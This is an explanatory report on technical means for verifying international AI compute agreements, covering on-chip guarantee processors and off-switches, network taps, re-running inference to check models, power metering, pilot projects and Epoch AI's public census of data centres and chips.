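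All of this depends on accurate operation counts. A guarantee processor could take them from counters on the chip, work them out from the chip's instructions or estimate them from power use. In a more ambitious version, the developer declares each operation and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to check that the results match. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 computing units. If it rechecked one operation in 192 at random, a developer who falsified 1,000 operations would have about a 0.5% chance of going undetected.

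A developer might also try to evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, saving the half-trained model elsewhere and loading it into a new run as "data", with the count back at zero. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could hash all incoming data and require an auditor's confirmation that it is genuine training data. Alternatively, it could accept only data that had existed for some minimum time. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs in a row and more than two years of waiting.

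The same records can also support a claim that something did *not* happen. If a developer with 10,000 H100s accounts for a month's capacity, about 10^25 FLOP including idle time, and no single model received more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the verifier knows that those chips didn't secretly train a model with more compute than that during the month.

The method still has gaps. A developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them in a system that sends each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single large model, so a lower limit might compensate. They see no comparable remedy for harmful intent, because a model that searches software for security holes does the same computation whether its user plans to repair or exploit them.

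### Proving compliance and compelling it

So far the guarantee processor has only reported. A developer could exceed the limit, and the only consequence would be that it couldn't produce a certificate. With an enforced rule, the processor would stop the run by blocking the operation that would take it past 10^25.

Reporting can only deter cheating, and deterrence fails when a government expects to gain enough from it. Enforcement works however much a government wants to cheat, provided that it can't defeat the chip's tamper protection. But a country that manufactures chips can still leave the agreement by making new ones without guarantee processors. Enforcement therefore only delays such a country, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly it could build up a second stock of chips.

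Petrie and colleagues also think an agreement based only on reporting could last. In their simple model, it is stable if three conditions hold: early detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10%, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times the status quo. These limits fit a simple break-even calculation. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government that valued winning at three times the status quo would cheat at the same odds.

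A *binding commitment* falls between reporting and outside enforcement. An owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot undo it. For example, the United States and China could each lock their chips for six months and promise to renew two months before the end. If one didn't renew, the other would have two months' warning. They could take turns locking a small share of their chips at a time, so neither would have to lock its whole stock first.

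The original concept, by co-author David Dalrymple, relied entirely on enforcement. The chips would apply an agreed set of rules by themselves and report to nobody, and no authority would need to know who owned them. Petrie and colleagues concluded that at least the early versions could not work this way. Many safety rules are too vague for a processor to check automatically, and nobody could justify that much trust in an untested device without physical inspections, which require knowing where the chips are.

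### Permission that expires

A simpler form of enforcement uses licences. A regulator gives a chip permission to run for a limited time and can decline to renew it, an arrangement engineers call a dead man's switch. A shutdown signal would be less reliable, because the chip's owner could block it.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version called offline licensing. The chip stops working unless its owner supplies an unused licence from the regulator, which doesn't require connecting the chip to the internet. Existing chips could support this within a year if they had three fairly common security features, which public documents suggest the H100 has. Physical attacks could defeat it, though they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Ansari describes a version from RAND in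 which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that is much harder to remove because it spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. An old licence won't work because each request uses a different number. The allowance falls with each operation and returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

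The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would occupy about 0.5% of the chip, assuming their transistors take up as much room as the others. Ansari considers 40,000 tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage, but even five times as many would take up only 2.5% of the chip.

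The large number of blocks is the main defence. If an attacker could disable one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, the chance of doing so for all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that each attempt is independent, so it would not hold if the blocks shared a design flaw. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

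### Three ways to meter a chip

Ansari compares these embedded blocks with FlexHEG's enclosed processor and with a cheaper option, reusing the *performance counters* already on many chips. The H100's counters record FLOP, memory use and data traffic, among other things, so that engineers can find faults and improve speed.

| | Embedded off-switches | Enclosed processor | Existing counters |
|---|---|---|---|
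| **How it works** | Thousands of blocks each control a small part of the chip | One processor checks what enters and leaves the chip | Firmware reads counters and could apply a limit |
| **Main strength** | An attacker must defeat a great many blocks | Designers can concentrate their defences in one enclosure | Needs the least new hardware |
| **Main weakness** | The blocks have no protective enclosure | One failure can compromise the whole device | Built for debugging, with little protection against the owner |

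Ansari recommends starting with the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and using enclosed processors for international agreements. This seems sensible because a government can fine or prosecute a domestic company that interferes with its counters, but has no such power over a rival state.

On-chip metering, FlexHEG claims and hardware off-switches are not ready to support a treaty. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative, and places all three in the R&D group, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The mechanisms that would help a treaty most are generally the least mature. Requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically is speculative, while physical inspection, which needs no new chips, is already deployable.

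### Attacks by governments and suppliers

O'Gara and colleagues say that protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, still needs research. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state could probably break into the best current enclosures. When they wrote, only four products on the market had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but researchers had broken an older IBM device of the same kind.

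Ansari argues, however, that even states would struggle to open and alter the thousands of chips in a cluster one at a time. If a skilled team needed a week for each chip, 100 teams would take almost two years to convert 10,000. This argument holds for a compute limit, since breaking it requires many chips, but not for secrets, because a thief may need to break into only one device to copy a model.

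A software flaw or a weakness planted at the factory would spread far more easily, since it could affect every chip in a production run. This is a serious problem for a US-China agreement, because each side would suspect any processor the other designed. The proposed remedy is to publish the design, then cut open randomly chosen chips and compare them with it. The parties could also put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each box and act only when two agreed. But a state involved in the design could hide a weakness that looks like an ordinary engineering choice, and Petrie and Aarne admit that this would be very hard to rule out. Using more suppliers would also create more chances for someone to plant a flaw that sabotages the chips.

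Relying on a single guarantee processor makes all these risks worse, because one successful attack could falsify everything it reports. A verifier would need outside evidence, such as from inspections or whistleblowers, to catch a device producing false certificates.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever signs a chip's licences can also withhold them, so a licensed chip would openly contain something close to the kill switch that China fears. Beijing already suspected Nvidia's H20 of containing a backdoor. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, would hold that power.

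The usual reply is to divide the key among several governments. If five of seven governments had to sign every rule, no group of four could impose one. But if the chips also needed regular licences from five of the seven, any three governments could shut them all down by refusing to sign. Accepting a licence from any one government would remove that danger, but a single government could then approve a breach. Any arrangement involves a choice between these risks. A later section discusses who should set the rules.

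The keys also need protection. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and losing every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips. Petrie also proposes making licences last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt a data centre.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a *baseline ruleset*, a short list of uses that nobody could ever block. For example, it might always allow chips to work in small clusters or to run a particular model that the parties had approved as safe. The list would limit the damage a hostile authority could do. But if someone found a dangerous loophole in it, the authority couldn't force owners to install a correction.

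Chips that only report avoid most of this problem because nobody can use them to stop an owner's work. A government could still punish owners who refused to share the reports, but Petrie and colleagues point out that determined states can already carry out extensive surveillance. Reporting looks much easier for rivals to accept in a first agreement than a shared off-switch.

### When evidence of tampering is enough

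Reporting also needs less physical security than enforcement. A *tamper-evident* box, the nuclear-style standard that Ansari favours, only has to show inspectors that someone has opened it, while a *tamper-proof* box has to stop an attacker from using the chip.

Random inspection favours the tamper-evident standard if inspectors can reach the chips. Suppose a government tampered with 10,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, and inspectors examined 50 at random. The chance that all 50 would be intact is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but a government would have to defeat the seals thousands of times without leaving a trace.

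Timing is a bigger weakness. If inspectors came every three months, they might discover the tampering two months after a month-long training run had finished. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each device send frequent signals that it is intact, so that inspectors could investigate as soon as the signals stopped. Tamper evidence would deter a state that feared being caught, but not one that had decided to break the agreement openly. If the agreement had to survive an open violation, it would need chips that destroyed themselves.

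### Prototypes and timetables

No production-grade FlexHEG exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use, but this is far from a sealed device that can certify a large training run. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* invited research proposals on whether the idea was feasible. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum essay from around early 2026, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from this fund and the Future of Life Institute in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month.

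The essay then found "no active flexHEG projects" and suggested that progress had stalled because hardware security is expensive and brings in little revenue. It did find two start-ups working on parts of the problem. Tamper Sec was developing physical protection that operators could add to existing servers, and Earendil was working on hardware that would destroy itself if tampered with. Petrie and Aarne think a major outside effort would need $10 million to $100 million to produce a working system, so the $4 million is less than half of their low estimate.

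Published timetables depend on how much security the parties want:

- **On-chip metering.** Development and wide deployment together would take 5.5 to eight years on the estimate that Ansari cites, which comes from CNAS's 2024 work and assumes that leading chip companies do the development.
- **FlexHEG built into new chips.** Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.
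- **FlexHEG through firmware or added parts.** Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if integration proves easy.
- **Fully tamper-proof chips.** The forum essay puts wide deployment at about 2032 to 2037, given ample funding and help from chipmakers.

These are estimates of what is possible, counted from when someone commits to the work. If manufacturers began building FlexHEG into their chips in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's range would run from late 2030 to late 2034. AI-assisted engineering might shorten the design stage, but factories would still have to produce the chips and data centres would have to install them. Any agreement reached before then would have to cover chips with no guarantee processor, which a verifier could monitor only from outside or with equipment added later.

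## Monitoring existing data centres: network taps, re-run workloads and power sensors

In the leading proposal for monitoring the AI chips already in data centres, the operator declares what work the chips are doing, and devices on the network cables record fingerprints of the data passing through. A small cluster that both sides trust then repeats a random sample of the declared work and compares the results. Power meters show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

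None of these methods requires new AI chips, so monitoring could start years before FlexHEG. Baker and colleagues think operators could add some of these devices even to chips with poor security. But nobody has yet shown the whole system working at a large data centre.

### What the operator declares and what the tap records

A declaration is essentially a log of jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each entry give the type of work, the user, the kind of chip, the model, the data and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). One entry in its example is a research job that took 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. An operator could invent such a log, so the verifier needs evidence that the operator doesn't control.

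A network tap gives the verifier access to a data centre's traffic. Most of the longer links in a data centre are optical fibres, and a glass splitter can divert 5 or 10% of the light to the verifier's equipment while the rest travels on. This is a *passive* tap, which adds no delay and cannot alter the traffic. An *active* tap receives the data and sends it on again, which adds delay but lets the tap remove anything suspicious.

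The equipment behind the tap records the time of each message, hashes the contents, signs the result and adds it to a log. The operator keeps the messages, so the verifier can't read them but would notice if the operator later altered them.

The operator might suspect the tap of sending out more than hashes. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, suggests putting a second splitter on the cable that runs from the tap to the verifier. The operator would see every bit the tap sends and could recompute the hashes from its own copies. The verifier could then build the tap with chips that only the verifier trusts. FlexHEG needs a processor that both governments trust, which may be its hardest requirement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* designs an entire verification system that doesn't need one.

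Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Traders have reasons to hide what they do, and regulators want complete records with exact times. The German stock exchange has disclosed that it uses dozens of such devices to capture traffic without loss.

A hash is useful only if the operator can later reproduce the original data exactly. This is difficult in AI data centres because every message travels with *headers*, which hold addresses and other delivery information, and operators rarely keep them. Either the tap must hash only the contents, or someone must store the headers as well, which would roughly triple the verifier's storage.

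### Traffic at the edge and traffic inside

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world *north-south*, and traffic between machines inside it *east-west*. North-south traffic includes users' questions, the model's answers and administrators' commands. East-west traffic includes the data that chips read from storage and the intermediate results they exchange while working on the same job.

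There is little north-south traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* uses figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek to calculate the traffic from a 256-chip unit of H100-class processors serving a language model. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. With packaging, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the total is 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second. An ordinary network card can handle 10 gigabits a second.

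A site with 200,000 chips would send and receive about 600 gigabits a second at this rate. Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, the taps would need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, a total of $885,000. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre from similar units for about $9.3 billion. The taps would add about 0.01% to that cost, and less if the traffic were closer to the original estimate.

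The links that connect one 256-chip unit to others during training can carry 204,800 gigabits a second, more than 250,000 times the north-south traffic in the example. That is too much to store, so the proposed solution is to put a splitter on every link and use an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. The operator can't tell which link the verifier is watching. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits a second, which one programmable chip should be able to process. The equipment would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million value.

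| Where the taps go | What passes there | Cost as a share of the data centre | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Questions, answers, commands | Under 0.01% | Messages hidden in ordinary traffic |
| Links to storage | Models, training data, saved checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% | Short bursts of very heavy traffic |
| Optical links between chips | Intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Too much data to record in full |

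The storage figure is uncertain because a more detailed calculation in the same note gives 0.6–0.75%. The range for links between chips depends on how deep in the network the taps go. Some short links use a cheaper kind of fibre that carries too little spare light for a splitter, and replacing the equipment at both ends accounts for much of the higher estimate. Splitters also weaken the signal on the live link, so they would probably cause more interruptions to training runs.

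Copper cables are harder to tap than optical fibre because a splitter only works on light. Nvidia's NVL72 system joins 72 chips in one rack with copper, and larger versions are coming, so optical taps will miss more of the traffic between chips. Tapping copper would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. Some of Google's systems link more than 9,000 chips in a single pod. If the taps covered only the connections between pods, a whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without its traffic passing through a tap.

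The edge taps could partly make up for this. Every instruction to the chips and every result has to cross the edge of the data centre, so perfect monitoring there would make the inner taps unnecessary. But an operator could hide messages in the headers or in the timing of ordinary traffic. Active taps would rewrite the headers and even out the timing, though by the research note's rough estimate, about 100 bits a second could still get through.

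At that rate, it would take about 2,500 years to smuggle out a model with a trillion weights of eight bits each. A 1,000-character message would take 80 seconds. Good edge taps could therefore stop an operator from removing a secretly trained model, but would do little to stop short answers from leaving. The note calls the amount of hidden traffic the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps alone are enough, and nobody has yet measured it on traffic from a real data centre.

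### From proof-of-training to checking inference

The idea of repeating part of a computation to check it began with training. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a plan for verifying limits on large training runs. The title refers to a language model from Google DeepMind. The plan had three parts:

- **Snapshots on the chip.** Firmware would occasionally store a hash of the weights that the chip was working on.
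- **A training transcript.** The developer would keep the code, the data and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training.
- **Inspection of chips.** Inspectors would read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that explained them. Tracking chips from the factory would show whether the developer had any others.

In *proof-of-training*, the verifier would check the transcript by loading one checkpoint, repeating the next stretch of training and seeing whether the result matched the following checkpoint. A developer could hardly make up a long sequence of checkpoints that passed this test without doing roughly the work it claimed.

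Repeating a sample of a run takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If the verifier repeats 30 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.9^30, or about 4%. But for a run of 10^25 FLOP, those 30 stretches still require 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would occupy 300 H100s for about a month.

Later proposals moved the recording off the chip and into network taps, so the verifier no longer has to rely on firmware in the prover's hands. They also added power meters to look for work missing from the transcript. Detecting code and data designed specifically to pass a partial re-run is an old problem that Baker and colleagues still list as unsolved.

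The other big change is that many researchers now want to verify inference first and training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as showing that the monitored chips only run permitted models. This could support a complete pause in training while companies continued to serve their customers. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would let the parties allow some training. Lui doesn't oppose the inference work, but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it.

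Lui's warning matters because the available technology could determine which limits a treaty can include. If inference checks are ready but training checks are not, governments could verify a total halt to training but not a lesser limit, such as a cap. A government that would accept a cap but not a halt would then have no verifiable agreement to sign.

### Re-running work that never repeats exactly

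To check inference, the trusted cluster loads the approved model, gives it the recorded question and compares the answer with the one the operator's chips produced. This is harder than it sounds because the same model can give slightly different results to the same question even when everyone is honest.

The reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. AI chips keep more figures but perform vast numbers of additions, in an order that depends on the kind of chip, the software and how many users' questions the chip is handling at once.

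These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later word then depends on that change. Hashes don't help here because they show only whether two files are identical.

The verifier can use the hash to confirm that the operator has handed over the original record, then run a separate test, with some tolerance, to check whether the approved model could plausibly have produced it.

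Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed such a test, *DiFR*, short for "divergence from reference". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server uses random numbers to choose among them. The trusted cluster reuses those random numbers to calculate which token it would have chosen at each point in the recorded answer. It bases each choice on the recorded tokens that came before, so an early difference doesn't affect the rest. Where its choice differs from the recorded token, it also measures how close the choice was. An honest server should disagree with the cluster rarely, and mostly on near-ties, while a server running another model will disagree more often and by wider margins.

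Suppose an honest server disagrees on 1% of tokens and a server running the wrong model on 10%. Over 1,000 tokens, the honest server would produce about 10 disagreements and the other about 100, so chance would almost never make the two look alike. The actual test is more sensitive because it also uses the size of each disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues found that 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a full-precision model almost perfectly from a version compressed to four-bit numbers, a much smaller change than swapping in a different model. A variant that compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needs only two tokens, but the operator has to record those fingerprints.

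An operator might hide information in the small deviations that the test permits. A stricter test would leave less room for this but raise more false alarms about honest servers. An alternative is to record enough about the software and the mix of users' questions to reproduce the computation bit for bit. That would remove the need to permit deviations, but *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes it as more speculative.

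### Checking that the totals add up

Re-running samples from the log can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the operator declared everything, because work missing from the log can't be sampled. The edge taps help detect undeclared work, and power meters provide a separate check.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full power draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. If the declared jobs should have kept the chips busy 60% of the time but the meters show them near full power all month, the operator needs to explain the difference. Power metering doesn't require knowing what the chips are computing, so it can cover racks wired with copper, which optical taps can't monitor.

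Power readings are hard to convert into a count of operations, because chips draw power while they wait for data and two jobs with the same number of operations can use different amounts of energy. Baker and colleagues list this conversion as an open problem. It requires estimating how efficiently a given cluster could have done a given job and how much power that would take.

A power meter that is accurate enough for a modest data centre might be nearly useless at the largest ones unless other evidence reduced the uncertainty. One current pilot is aiming for an error of 10% or less. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 10% error could let work equal to the output of 1,000 chips go undetected, and those chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same error would cover the output of 10,000 chips, which could reach that total in about a month. Averaging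 over many chips would reduce random errors, but not an error that affected every chip in the same way. Dean and Larsen argue that robust auditing could hold the overall error in a company's compute accounts to about 6% even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, which would still leave 6,000 chips' worth of work unexplained at the larger site.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Workloads need to be re-run somewhere neutral, because the operator won't send its users' conversations or its model to a rival's computers, and the verifier won't accept a re-run on the operator's own machines. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a scheme with two parts, a neutral site of this kind and special-purpose verification hardware that operators would install in ordinary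 data centres.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes hardware in the ordinary data centre that produces *cryptographic commitments*, records such as hashes that fix what the data was without revealing it. The operator later brings the data to the neutral data centre, where agreed software confirms that the data matches the commitments, runs the checks and releases only the result. Both sides can inspect the software line by line beforehand. Unlike a human inspector, who can't be made to forget a secret, the software can discard everything except the result.

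The verifier also has secrets. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. The neutral data centre would therefore have to protect each side's data from the other.

Harack considers Confidential Computing, an existing chip feature for running an agreed program on private data, good enough to start with for commercial models. But its designers didn't build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China, so Harack doesn't think states should rely on it for their most sensitive secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes protecting the checking environment by repeating each computation on separate machines, comparing the results and physically monitoring the equipment. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace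 the repetition if they ever become practical.

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose a scenario in which verification would be hard. In it, developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover some of that work. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing with what existed in 2025, but that even in this scenario they could do so after about five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner.

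They were much more pessimistic about mobile military devices, rating the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after five years of work. A data centre stays in one place and has a few cables that a verifier can tap, whereas a drone moves around and may run its model without any connection. No army wants a rival to examine its drones' software or learn where they are. States could still verify where and how the model was trained, but they would probably have to leave its behaviour on the battlefield out of the agreement.

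### One claim from start to finish

Suppose an operator has to show that a cluster of 256 H100s runs only inference on an approved model. A check built from these parts might work as follows:

1. Both sides put the approved model's hash on a list. Inspectors confirm where every cable leaves the cluster, install taps and seal the equipment.
2. The operator clears the chips' memory and loads the model over a tapped link. The hash in the log has to match the one on the list.
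3. Users start sending questions. The taps log a hash and a time for each question and answer, while the operator keeps the text and the random numbers behind each answer.
4. A week later, the verifier picks 300 log entries at random. The operator delivers the matching records to the trusted cluster.
5. The trusted cluster checks each record against its hash, runs the approved model on the question and measures how far the recorded answer departs from its own.
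6. The verifier compares the total number of tokens with the power readings. A cluster that can produce 385,000 tokens a second but logged half as many at full power would prompt questions.
7. The verifier receives a pass or a fail, with none of the users' text.

If another model had produced 1% of the answers, the chance that the 300 sampled answers would include none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The check also takes little compute, since 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each contain 300,000 tokens, which is less than one second of the cluster's output. Catching a share of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 samples, or less than ten seconds of output.

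The operator can't avoid the check by preparing good records for the chosen entries, because it committed to all of them before the verifier chose. It could refuse to produce a record or say it had lost one, so the agreement would have to treat missing records as failures once they exceeded a small allowance.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists four claims that tapped traffic might support: that only approved models run, that no unreported training takes place, that nobody uses approved models for forbidden purposes, and that safety tests examine the real model rather than a decoy. The sampling described above mainly addresses the first claim. Ruling out secret training depends more on power readings and on limiting hidden traffic, especially if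 the training fits inside a single rack.

Forbidden purposes are harder still to detect, because someone has to judge what each answer will be used for. The trusted cluster could run an automated classifier over the sampled text, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as a forbidden purpose. An owner could also use an approved model for AI research all month, and every answer would pass the test. Checking which model is running therefore won't be enough if an agreement aims to slow AI-assisted research.

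### The first pilots

Two companies are trying to turn these designs into working equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, the successor to the H100. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. The account contains no results for the combined system.

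Wiping a rack's memory matters because it shows that the chips hold no undeclared model or data. In an early test, the wipe reportedly took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Operators might avoid much of the problem by keeping storage drives outside the rack, where taps could monitor the connection. A 24-hour wipe would still be too disruptive for frequent, unannounced checks.

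*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan by Lucid, a start-up, to find out how well such a system resists attack. Lucid is adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that will keep running its normal work on them. The equipment will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded. It will record measurements of the network traffic but not its contents. Unlike the tap-based designs, it relies partly on attestation by the chips themselves.

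The institute's own team will attack the system, following a test plan that it sets and Lucid doesn't see in advance. The institute and Lucid will agree on publication rules before testing begins and publish the results even if the system fails. To succeed, the system has to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10%, and detect both chips moved without permission and network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid also has to fix every serious security flaw the team finds. The project has 18 months, and its launch announcement includes no results.

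This arrangement addresses a weakness in the field. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo, which found good progress on the algorithms but little on almost everything needed to deploy them. The review rated the security of the re-run servers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track", and found that attack testing of re-run systems had not started. Most of the evidence so far concerns cooperative operators, which is some way from showing that the methods would work against a hostile government.

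According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, the tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026. A treaty to pause training at that point would probably have meant shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Verification tools would let data centres switch back on for permitted work. The tools are therefore very valuable to companies that earn their revenue from inference, and a government would accept a pause much more easily if it spared this revenue.

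Scale is the biggest gap between the pilots and a treaty. Lucid's sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of the 100,000 or more in a large data centre, and the company says nobody has solved how to scale up. Larger sites need more devices, and inspectors have to be sure that each is in the right place and that no cable bypasses it. Lucid also accepts that its system can't verify anything about undeclared chips or chips without the equipment.

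## Finding undeclared chips: what Epoch AI's public census can and cannot see

Every check described so far applies to chips that the verifier knows about. A government could let inspectors monitor all of those and train a forbidden model at a site it never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten split the control of AI hardware into three tasks:

- **Preventing escape.** Chips at monitored sites must not do forbidden work. Network taps, re-runs and power meters serve this purpose.
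- **Tracking new chips.** Every chip that leaves a factory must end up at a monitored site.
- **Finding hidden chips.** The parties must locate existing chips that someone failed to declare when the agreement began.

If tracking works perfectly, the search for hidden chips only has to succeed once, at the start, because no new chips can reach a secret site afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on preventing escape than on the other two tasks. They also expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

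The best public evidence on how a search for undeclared chips might go comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where the largest data centres are.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch learns about many data centres from company announcements and news reports, but sometimes it has to search. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

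The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing goes on inside, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, then uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch converts this estimate into electrical power and divides by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. It often has to infer the type of chip from the site's owner and opening date.

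Documents are a second source of evidence. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes the owner's name and the number of generators and buildings. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

The method can fail when cooling equipment is misidentified or hard to see. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but a state hiding a data centre might accept the inconvenience.

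### How much of the world's stock Epoch has found

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, report that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, and that it has identified the facilities that house about 15%.

The 20.2 million figure is measured in H100-equivalents, so it differs from the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Of the 4.5 million outside the traced group, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers collectively and 3.36 million to "other" owners, which include smaller companies and unknown buyers.

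When Epoch AI traces chips to a company, it estimates how much computing power the company owns but does not record where any particular chip is. Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest four or five customers. Epoch divides that revenue among companies such as Microsoft and Meta using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, according to its *Methodology* for the ownership data. Epoch's ownership estimates are also too rough to expose a secret site. Its range for Google's custom chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap 140 times the size of a 10,000-chip cluster. Its figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which one estimate put at more than 100,000 in 2024.

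The 15% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same sites would account for 12% of a total of 20.2 million. Both percentages are out of date. By late November 2026 Epoch AI covered 99 sites, and on 3 December it estimated its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. In 13 months, researchers using public and commercial sources roughly tripled their coverage, even as the world's stock of chips grew rapidly.

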